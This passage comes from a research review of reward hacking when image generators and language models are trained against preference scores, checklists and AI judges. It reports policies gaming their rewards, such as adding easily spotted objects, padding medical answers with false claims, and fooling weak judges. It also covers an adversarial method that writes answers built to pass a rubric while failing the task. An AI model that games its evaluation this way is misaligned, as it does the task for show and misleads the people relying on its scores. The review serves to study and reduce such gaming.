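Ban and colleagues trained each configuration with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They also saved five checkpoints per run, then selected the best one and reported its result on the same 1,000 prompts. The confidence intervals are about 2.5 points either way. If five equally good checkpoints had independent errors of that size, the best would look about 1.5 points better than it was. This selection bias affects all the runs similarly, so it matters more for the preference-only run's result of 0.507 than for comparisons between rewards.

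### How each reward fails alone

With preference as the only reward, the score kept rising while Gemini's assessment of the pictures levelled off and then declined. The pictures gained generic embellishments and lost content that users had requested. With the Arena model, the pictures stayed at least as attractive as the base model's but followed their prompts less closely as training continued. The compression argument predicts this, because a single score can rise when a picture becomes more beautiful, even if it loses a requested object.

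Adding explicit measurements to vague scores does not guarantee success either. The reward mix published with DiffusionNFT combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, and adds GenEval and a text reward in separate stages. Images from the model trained on this mix beat the base model's only 29 percent of the time.

The faithfulness checklist is far more explicit than the preference score, yet training on it alone gave a much worse result, 0.366. The images lost detail, probably because a flat, simple cat gets the same yes to "Is there a cat?" as a beautifully drawn one. The omission argument could explain the lost detail, but not the loss of requested styles and scenery, because the checklist has questions about both. Perhaps the judge counted a faint hint of a style as a yes.

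Combining the two rewards raised the win rate to 0.589 and brought back the requested content, but the policy began adding objects that made the answers to the judge's questions obvious. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The policy drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse is easy for a judge looking for toys to spot, and none of the questions penalizes it because they check only for requested things.

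The quality of the preference model, the vague part of the reward, also mattered. Ban and colleagues repeated the run with constraints on strict prompts, using preference models trained on fewer votes. The win rate was 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. Increasing the votes from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the win rate by 7 points, compared with 5.3 points from adding the constraint checklist.

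### When extra details are unwelcome

The constraint checklist is meant to remove additions like the wooden horse. When it was applied to every prompt, it also removed things users would have liked. An empty background can't contain an unrequested object, and in one example the policy replaced the whole background with flat white.

Whether an addition is a fault depends on the request. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style would probably not mind flowers beside it. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore sorted the 10,000 training prompts into three groups:

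| Type of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,140 | A top-down pixel-art spaceship with no background |
| Neutral | 4,443 | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named landmarks |
| Open | 2,405 | "cat in red moccasins" |

The remaining 12 could not be classified. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts without seeing Gemini's answers. They agreed with Gemini on 89.5 percent of the decisions between strict and not strict, the only ones the gate uses.

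Restricting the constraints to strict prompts raised Gemini's win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 with the Arena preference model and from 0.520 to 0.581 with PickScore. The same explicit constraints therefore helped more when the reward left them out for about two-thirds of the prompts.

Whether the constraints improved on preference and faithfulness alone is less certain. Judged by Gemini, the gain was 5.3 points with the Arena model but only 0.4 with PickScore. Judged by GPT-5.4, it was 0.4 points with the Arena model and 7.4 with PickScore. (The paper's text gives Gemini's gains as 7.1 and 4.9 points, which doesn't match its tables.) On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, which had not been used to select checkpoints, the constraints raised the win rate only from 0.556 to 0.563. Without the gate, they lowered it to 0.499. The gate's clearest benefit is that it prevents the damage the constraints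 do when applied everywhere.

### Why a veto beat a bonus

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of the model trained with gated constraints and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text to images that needed none, for example on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as that of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow.

They built a detector for each fault, using the same judge as for the checklists. The lettering detector examines one picture at a time. The style detector compares the rollout with a picture from the base model to determine which looks more photographic, because it is hard to tell from a single picture how much realism is too much. It runs only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

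An obvious way to use a detector is to add a bonus for passing it. Ban and colleagues used it as a veto instead. If a detector finds a fault, the picture loses any positive preference reward:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if an active detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A picture that passes gains nothing.

Suppose 80 percent of pictures pass the lettering detector, and the program normalises the bonus like the other rewards. The bonus is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so its standard deviation is 0.4. After normalisation, a pass adds $(1-0.8)/0.4 = +0.5$ and a failure adds $(0-0.8)/0.4 = -2$. The three pictures below have average faithfulness scores, so their normalised faithfulness reward is zero.

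| Picture | Preference reward | Total with bonus | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, no faults | +1 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Attractive, garbled lettering | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dull, no faults | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the bonus, the dull picture scores higher than the attractive one with bad lettering, so training favours dull pictures as the safe choice. With the veto, bad lettering cancels the reward for attractiveness, but a dull picture still loses a full point.

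The bonus also grows as the fault becomes rarer. If a share $p$ of the pictures passes, the gap between passing and failing is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.5 when 80 percent pass, 4.6 at 95 percent and 10 at 99 percent. A detector for a rare fault could then outweigh everything else in the reward, even when it flags a picture wrongly. The veto can never remove more than the preference model gave. It also avoids the weakness of the fixed text penalty in *RULER*, which was small enough for a policy to offset with reward from elsewhere.

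The results fit this reasoning. With the Arena preference model, Gemini's win rate was 0.526 for the bonus and 0.635 for the veto. With PickScore, it was 0.419 for the bonus and 0.571 for the veto. Letting the detectors veto pictures regardless of whether a fault was relevant to the prompt lowered the win rate from 0.635 to 0.559 with the Arena model, but made almost no difference with PickScore.

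The veto doesn't change the faithfulness reward, so training can still reinforce a picture with garbled lettering if the picture contains everything requested. It also has no effect on a faulty picture whose preference reward is already negative.

### What the detectors changed

Adding the detectors did not improve the overall result. Gemini's win rate went from 0.642 to 0.635 with the Arena model and from 0.581 to 0.571 with PickScore, and both changes were within the margin of error.

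The models did differ in where they won and lost. Gemini attributed 9 percent of the wins of the model trained with detectors to cleaner lettering and 16 percent to faithfulness, compared with 3 and 9 percent for the model trained without them. But the model with detectors also had more clear losses to the base model, 234 compared with 204, and only 92 of these were on prompts where the other model also clearly lost. Ban and colleagues did not repeat the audit, so they don't show how much rarer the two faults became. The new losses could come from faults that no detector covers, as we would expect from the omission argument, or from differences between two training runs.

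Because the two models failed on different prompts, Ban and colleagues averaged them. Each run had trained a small set of weight changes on top of the frozen base model, and the combined model uses half of each set:

$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac12\Delta\theta_1 + \tfrac12\Delta\theta_2.$$

This raised Gemini's win rate to 0.660 with the Arena model and to 0.626 with PickScore. On the outside prompts, the win rate was 0.601, compared with 0.563 for each of the two original models. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave only 0.644 and 0.561 on the validation prompts, so the benefit came mainly from combining different runs.

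The new model won 56 percent of comparisons on prompts where only the model without detectors had lost, and 40 percent on prompts where only the model with detectors had lost. This may be because averaging halves any change found in only one run, including habits learned from a flaw in its reward, while keeping changes common to both. Ban and colleagues did not test this explanation. A useful control would be to average two runs with the same reward but different random seeds.

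### Under-specified prompts

Ban and colleagues took the training prompts from real Arena users. They removed one-line prompts with too little detail, requests to edit an existing image, prompts that depend on obscure names, and prompts not in fluent English.

In an early comparison, they trained one model on 100,000 unfiltered prompts and another on 10,000 filtered ones, using the same preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards for both. They report that the model trained on unfiltered prompts got worse substantially faster, but they show no curve over training steps. The only figure they give is that this model lost to the filtered version by 0.036.

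Under-specified prompts could plausibly have this effect. "Cat in red moccasins" supports only a few questions, and a capable model will usually satisfy all of them. When every rollout for a prompt passes the whole checklist, the faithfulness scores are equal and don't affect the comparison. The constraint reward is also switched off for open prompts, so only the preference score, the vague part of the reward, is left to separate good rollouts from bad ones. Training on preference alone gave some of the worst results in the study.

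The experiment can't confirm that, because the filter removed several kinds of prompt at once and the two pools differed tenfold in size. Prompts that ask the model to edit a photograph it was never given could do just as much harm. The validation prompts passed through the same filter, and Gemini expanded each one into a detailed description before the models drew it, so the win rates are weak evidence of how the trained models handle a short prompt as typed.

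### A second model

Ban and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Ideogram-4, a 9.3-billion-parameter model known for rendering text well. Training damaged that ability, so they added a reward for accurate text to every run. For each requested phrase, half of this reward depends on an exact match and the rest on partial matches. The reward doesn't apply to prompts that request no text.

| Training reward (plus text reward) | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
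|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.401 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.451 |
| … and constraints on strict prompts | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

The three rewards rank in the same order in every column. The preference reward alone damaged Ideogram-4 much more than it had damaged FLUX.2-dev, perhaps because Ideogram-4 was the stronger model to begin with. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking after adding the constraints, so they built no detectors for it.

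The two judges disagreed about the middle row. With the Arena preference model, Gemini rated the trained model worse than the base model, while GPT-5.4 rated it better. With PickScore, their ratings were reversed. Human judgment is therefore needed to settle whether training helped.

### What Arena's users preferred

Ban and colleagues entered three of their trained models in Arena's public ranking, where users compared them with other models without knowing which was which. The ranking converts votes into a score similar to a chess rating. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of votes.

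| Model | Arena score | Expected share of votes against its base model |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, base model | 1133 ± 14 | – |
| … trained with gated constraints | 1190 | 58% |
| … average of two trained models | 1202 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram-4, base model | 1204 ± 4 | – |
| … trained with gated constraints | 1224 ± 13 | 53% |

The gain for FLUX.2-dev is far larger than the uncertainty. The gain for Ideogram-4 is modest, and the two intervals barely avoid overlapping, as the base model's ends at 1208 and the trained model's starts at about 1211. The trained Ideogram-4 still scored higher than any open model on the ranking as of September 4, 2026. For FLUX.2-dev, the expected shares of 58 and 60 percent are somewhat below Gemini's win rates of 0.642 and 0.660, as one would expect if the judge overstates the improvement.

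Like the votes in *RULER*, these votes are strong evidence against reward hacking in the finished models. But they are not fully independent of the training, because the Arena preference model learned from earlier votes on the same website. The policy may therefore have learned the tastes of Arena's users in particular. Those users also give limited weight to accuracy. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Recraft V4 came fourth of eleven commercial systems at following difficult prompts but only 29th in the public ranking.

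Arena's users never voted on the models trained on preference alone, on preference and faithfulness, or with ungated constraints. Their votes show that the whole recipe works, but the evidence for what each checklist contributes still comes from Gemini's and GPT-5.4's judgments. The closest human evidence is the 274 votes from the earlier study, in which PickScore with an added faithfulness checklist won 56 percent of the time.

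## Experiments on text tasks: how a checklist itself is exploited

The most detailed experiments on rubric rewards used language models that give text answers, so their results apply to images only by analogy. They are still useful because they separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric, which studies of image generators have rarely done.

### One rubric, two sets of judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. In each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

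A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then evaluated the answers in two ways. First, it applied the same rubrics to the same answers. A judge failure was a criterion that the training judge credited but the panel rejected. Second, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the base model's without seeing the rubric. If the trained answer satisfied the rubric better but was worse overall, the rubric had probably omitted something.

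### When the judge is wrong

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
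| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak judge agreed with the panel on five out of six criteria before training, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was wrong. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a judge will be during training, because training favours the answers that the judge overrates. The rise was about as large with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

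HealthBench, an outside test with criteria written by physicians, showed the same split. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge it reached 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at the end. (The paper says the weak run lost 25 percent of its gain, but these scores give about 19 percent.)

The 53,447 wrong credits fall into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied one. In the second, the judge credited a point that the answer only implied. In the third, the judge accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

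Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately made the judge fail by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

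Running three strong judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

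### When the rubric is incomplete

Even with the stronger judge, the result depended on whether the evaluation panel used the rubric. In the medical run, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent without it. Of the 432 prompts where both evaluations produced a majority winner, the trained policy's answer won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, or 70 percent.

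The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what got worse:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting helps explain this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require it to be free of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second. The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

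The omission argument predicts this result, but the evidence has limits. Even in the comparison without the rubric, the judges' instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and required them to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the style the policy had learned. No people rated the answers, and each configuration had only one training run.

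The two failures also overlap. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. A better judge therefore prevented some of the damage that might otherwise be blamed on the rubric.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduced the reversal in medicine with Qwen3-4B, but attributes it to adding up the criteria, which lets easy extras make up for missing the one decision that matters. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

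They then trained policies on the same criteria, combined in different ways. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
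| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria combine recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Missing criteria could explain much of the rest.

The reversal did not occur in writing tasks, where appropriateness rose by 16 points and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, excluding ties, one of these judges preferred the base model in 90 percent of pairs and the other in 1 percent. An estimate of how often rubrics fail in this way can therefore depend heavily on which judge is used.

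Scores on a criterion can fall even when the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily in chat training while the total rubric score rose. Other criteria in the rubric carried much more weight. When the researchers grouped the criteria by subject and normalised each group separately, the policy kept more of its conciseness, and its average win rate late in training on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark rose from 67.4 to 72.5 percent.

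### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. The method scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same reduced list so that GRPO can compare them fairly. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is absent.

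The method makes the reward noisier for some answers than for others. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer is above its group's average on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ the criterion's weight. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's total lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose all weights are 1 and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. If an answer leads by 1 on a single criterion, the variance of its lead is 0.25. If it leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, the total lead is the same but the variance is 0.025. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

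Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, independently scored answers to questions from other benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 percent. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

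The table gives the independent scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing half the criteria recovered about two-thirds of the late decline in medicine and two-fifths in science. This dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better models than late training with dropout, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge. Removing 60 percent of the criteria gave a late average of 27.7 in medicine, slightly worse than removing none.

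The gains in medicine are also within the variation between runs. The 4-billion-parameter model first had a late average of 26.2 with 50 percent dropout and 23.2 without it, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1. Another team, Xia and colleagues, tested 50 percent dropout on a model of the same size and found late gains of 1.6 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks, which supports the method.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each drops out independently half the time, at least one remains in three cases out of four. A variant that removes similar criteria together raised the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest gain is relative to the weak repeat run.

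Dropout can reduce how much a model gains by fooling the judge on a particular item, but it doesn't directly protect against an incomplete rubric because it can't add the missing criteria.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Automatically generated rubrics can easily be incomplete. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested generated rubrics on tasks that have no valid answer, so an honest response has to say that there is none. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, dishonest answers exploited even the best generator's rubrics at least 36 percent of the time. This measurement is fragile, because changing only the set-up that verified the exploits moved one generator's rate between 33 and 76 percent.

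Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team, look for such exploits before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. A language model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task.
2. The usual judge checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, without the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
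4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

In the paper's example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. The attacker answers that the capital is Paris and that Paris is in Asia. This earns full marks until the revised rubric also checks the location. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

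The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by the model identified the better answer 70.11 percent of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.09 percent of the time. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain did not come from much longer lists. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out bad answers, since accuracy reached only 71.69 percent when it merely described possible faults.

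Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard was 56.6 percent, compared with 54.1 for the original rubrics and 53.5 before training. The adjustment makes it less likely that longer or more heavily formatted answers explain the gain. But the experiments did not track an independent score during training, so the evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect. The same language model is also used as the attacker, the judge of faults and the repairer, so a fault it cannot detect will stay in the rubric.

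### What carries over to pictures

Judge failure and rubric omission also occur in image tasks. LLaVA failed as a judge when numbers painted into the turtle pictures misled it. The faithfulness checklist of Ban and colleagues had omissions, because it did not penalise extra objects or garbled lettering.

Judge failure may be harder to reduce for images than for text. A text judge receives the exact words of an answer, and the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued mostly concern how strictly it applies a criterion. An image judge must also identify what the picture shows, and even o4-mini miscounted overlapping zebras. A more capable judge may therefore reduce failure by less than the sevenfold seen in text.

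Padding, however, is probably less useful in pictures. A policy can add a paragraph to a text answer without changing the rest, but a picture has a fixed size, so a new object covers or crowds something else, and viewers notice because they judge the picture as a whole. It may be easier to gain points by making each requested thing large, plain and unmistakable, which would be consistent with the simple scenes that detector rewards produced. Graphics code is more like text because it can get longer, as it did in *RULER* under the per-prompt rubrics.

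The visual result closest to the medical reversal comes from the Arena run trained on the faithfulness checklist alone. Its pictures usually lost to the base model's, but Gemini judged them, and the result does not separate the judge's errors from gaps in the checklist.

An experiment with two groups of human raters could separate flaws in the checklist from the judge's visual errors. Researchers would train an image generator on per-prompt checklists alone, using a strong judge and several random seeds, and pair its pictures with the base model's. One group would answer the checklist's questions about each picture. The other would choose the picture they prefer without seeing the checklist. If the first group finds that the trained model's picture satisfies more of the checklist but the second group prefers the base model's, the judge's misreading of images cannot explain the difference.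 Researchers could then compare the share of such pairs with the 70 percent in the medical run, separately for strict and open prompts.

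## Remedies that leave the criterion unchanged

The comparisons so far varied what the reward measures. Several teams have instead kept a reward with known faults, such as PickScore or the text reward, and changed how training uses it. If the images then degrade less at the same score, a vague or narrow criterion can't be the whole cause of reward hacking.

Some of these remedies only change the size of individual updates. Others keep the policy close to the base model or to a set of good pictures, which adds information about quality that the reward lacks.

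### Clipping that never took effect

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that GRPO's upper clipping limit, which caps how far one update can reinforce a good rollout, hardly ever takes effect in flow models. At each denoising step, the old and new policies draw the next image from Gaussians with the same amount of noise but different centres. If the centres differ by $\Delta\mu$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{dt}$, the probability ratio $\rho$ satisfies

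$$\log\rho = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2 dt} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma\sqrt{dt}},$$

where $z$ is the random noise in the old policy's draw. The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative and pulls the ratio below 1. If the centre has moved by one standard deviation of the noise, the ratio exceeds 1 in 31 percent of draws. If it has moved by four, the ratio exceeds 1 in only 2 percent.

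In one measured Flow-GRPO run, no update reached the upper clipping limit at any step, while many reached the lower limit at the last step. Clipping therefore restricted some of the updates that make low-scoring pictures rarer, but none of those that reinforce high-scoring ones.

Their correction adds the missing term back and multiplies the result by $\sigma\sqrt{dt}$, which centres the log ratio on zero and makes its spread similar at every step. They also reweight the steps, because the gradients had varied about 20-fold from step to step. After the correction, the gradients varied about 2.5-fold.

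The table shows runs with and without the correction. None used a KL penalty. The independent score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the base model scores 1.

| Model and reward | Reward score, uncorrected | Reward score, corrected | Independent score, uncorrected | Independent score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
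| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The corrected runs scored better on independent measures at almost the same reward. Without the correction, lettering took up more and more of the picture during text training, until the scene around it collapsed. Some FLUX pictures developed horizontal and vertical stripes. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures clearly favoured the corrected models on image quality.

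Without the correction, the policy generated nearly identical faces from different starting noise and bodies that were out of proportion, though the numbers in the PickScore row look harmless.

The correction doesn't remove all the damage. With the GenEval reward, Stable Diffusion's independent score stayed 11 percent below the base model's. The corrected Stable Diffusion runs used a third of the uncorrected runs' learning rate, so smaller updates could explain part of the benefit, though the two rates are hard to compare because the correction rescales the gradients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't eliminate hacking that comes from the reward model itself.

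### Weak and brittle signals

Another remedy targets the tiny score gaps that GRPO inflates when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, replace that advantage with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma},$$

where $\Delta r$ is a rollout's lead over its group's average. They then normalise over the whole batch. With $\gamma = 1$, a lead of 0.10 counts a hundred times as much as a lead of 0.01, instead of ten times.

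Training FLUX.1-dev on a mixture of CLIP and HPSv2.1 with ordinary DanceGRPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while training with the new advantage raised it to 0.67. On a benchmark of long prompts, the new method scored 68.3, better than DanceGRPO's 65.7 but below the base model's 69.2.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested leaving out the division. This raised the held-out HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32 in training on the text reward, and from 6.73 to 6.91 in training on GenEval. The base model scored 9.70, so inflated gaps explain little of the drop in these runs. Inflated gaps may matter more for closely clustered scores such as HPSv2's.

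Sharpness is a different weakness of learned scorers. Some training methods pass the scorer's gradient straight into the generator, which can then find small changes to the pixels that raise the score without improving the picture. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to an adversarial attack on a classifier. They replace the reward with its lowest value among nearly identical pictures:

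$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the allowed change. Suppose one picture scores 0.30 but drops to 0.22 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.28 and drops only to 0.27. The original reward ranks the first picture higher, but the flattened reward ranks the second higher. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, so a picture also has to keep its score when the model changes slightly.

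During training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, the sharpness of the reward correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence of causation, because sharpness and the scores could both change simply as training goes on. The comparison of training methods is more informative. Adding flattening to AlignProp, an existing method, raised the training reward from 24.93 to 32.02. It also raised the held-out PickScore from 20.21, which was below the original model's 20.55, to 21.53. Since both rose, flattening did more than slow the training down.

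The gains in PickScore were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3. In a study with 17 people, the flattened versions won between 57 and 65 percent of the visual comparisons, but Kim and Sim treat this result only as supporting evidence. They did not test the method with GRPO, which doesn't use the scorer's gradient and so follows brittle directions less directly.

### Changing the anchor

A KL penalty has a definite effect on where training should end. If training fully optimises a reward $R$ with penalty weight $\beta$, the final distribution is

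$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big).$$

If two pictures are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.01$.

The ordinary penalty applies to every rollout, but He and colleagues argue that only rollouts with misleading scores need it. They identify these by comparing each rollout's win rate within the batch under the training reward with its average win rate under two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Only about 10 percent of rollouts are penalized. A picture that beats 95 percent of the batch on text accuracy but only 10 and 20 percent on the other two scorers would probably be among them, since the difference is $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$.

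GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the two have drifted too far apart. To favour variety among good pictures, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by that picture's distance from the most similar one in its group.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Steps | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
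| None (base model) | – | text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, ordinary penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Text, GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.0 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, ordinary penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

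GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. The runs with the ordinary penalty also left out the division by the standard deviation. GARDO's diversity scores are somewhat inflated because the measure uses the same network as the training bonus. GARDO also does not leave the criterion entirely unchanged. The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward help determine which pictures the penalty applies to, so their vague standards of quality affect the result without being part of the reward.

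Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, found that the ordinary penalty works less well as the policy drifts from the base model. Training computes the penalty on the policy's own partly denoised images, which become unlike anything the base model was trained on, so the base model's predictions for them are unreliable. When the researchers trained the video generator Cosmos2.5 with a large penalty weight of 0.1, the divergence levelled off, but noisy textures still appeared in later videos.

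DDRL instead adds the ordinary diffusion training loss on a stored set of good examples. These can be either real videos or pictures that the base model generated before reinforcement learning. In theory, the final distribution has the same form as before, with the stored data in place of the base model.

Fifteen researchers compared videos from the base Cosmos2.5 model with videos from versions trained for 256 iterations, without knowing which model had made which video. They preferred the base model's videos to those from the models trained with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, even though those models had higher rewards. They preferred the videos from the model trained with DDRL to the base model's.

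DDRL also worked on still images with the text reward, using only images generated by the base model as stored data. Its text accuracy was lower than Flow-GRPO's (0.82 versus 0.85), but its share of human votes was 22 percentage points higher. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO tended to simplify the picture around a large central caption.

### Reference pictures in place of written criteria

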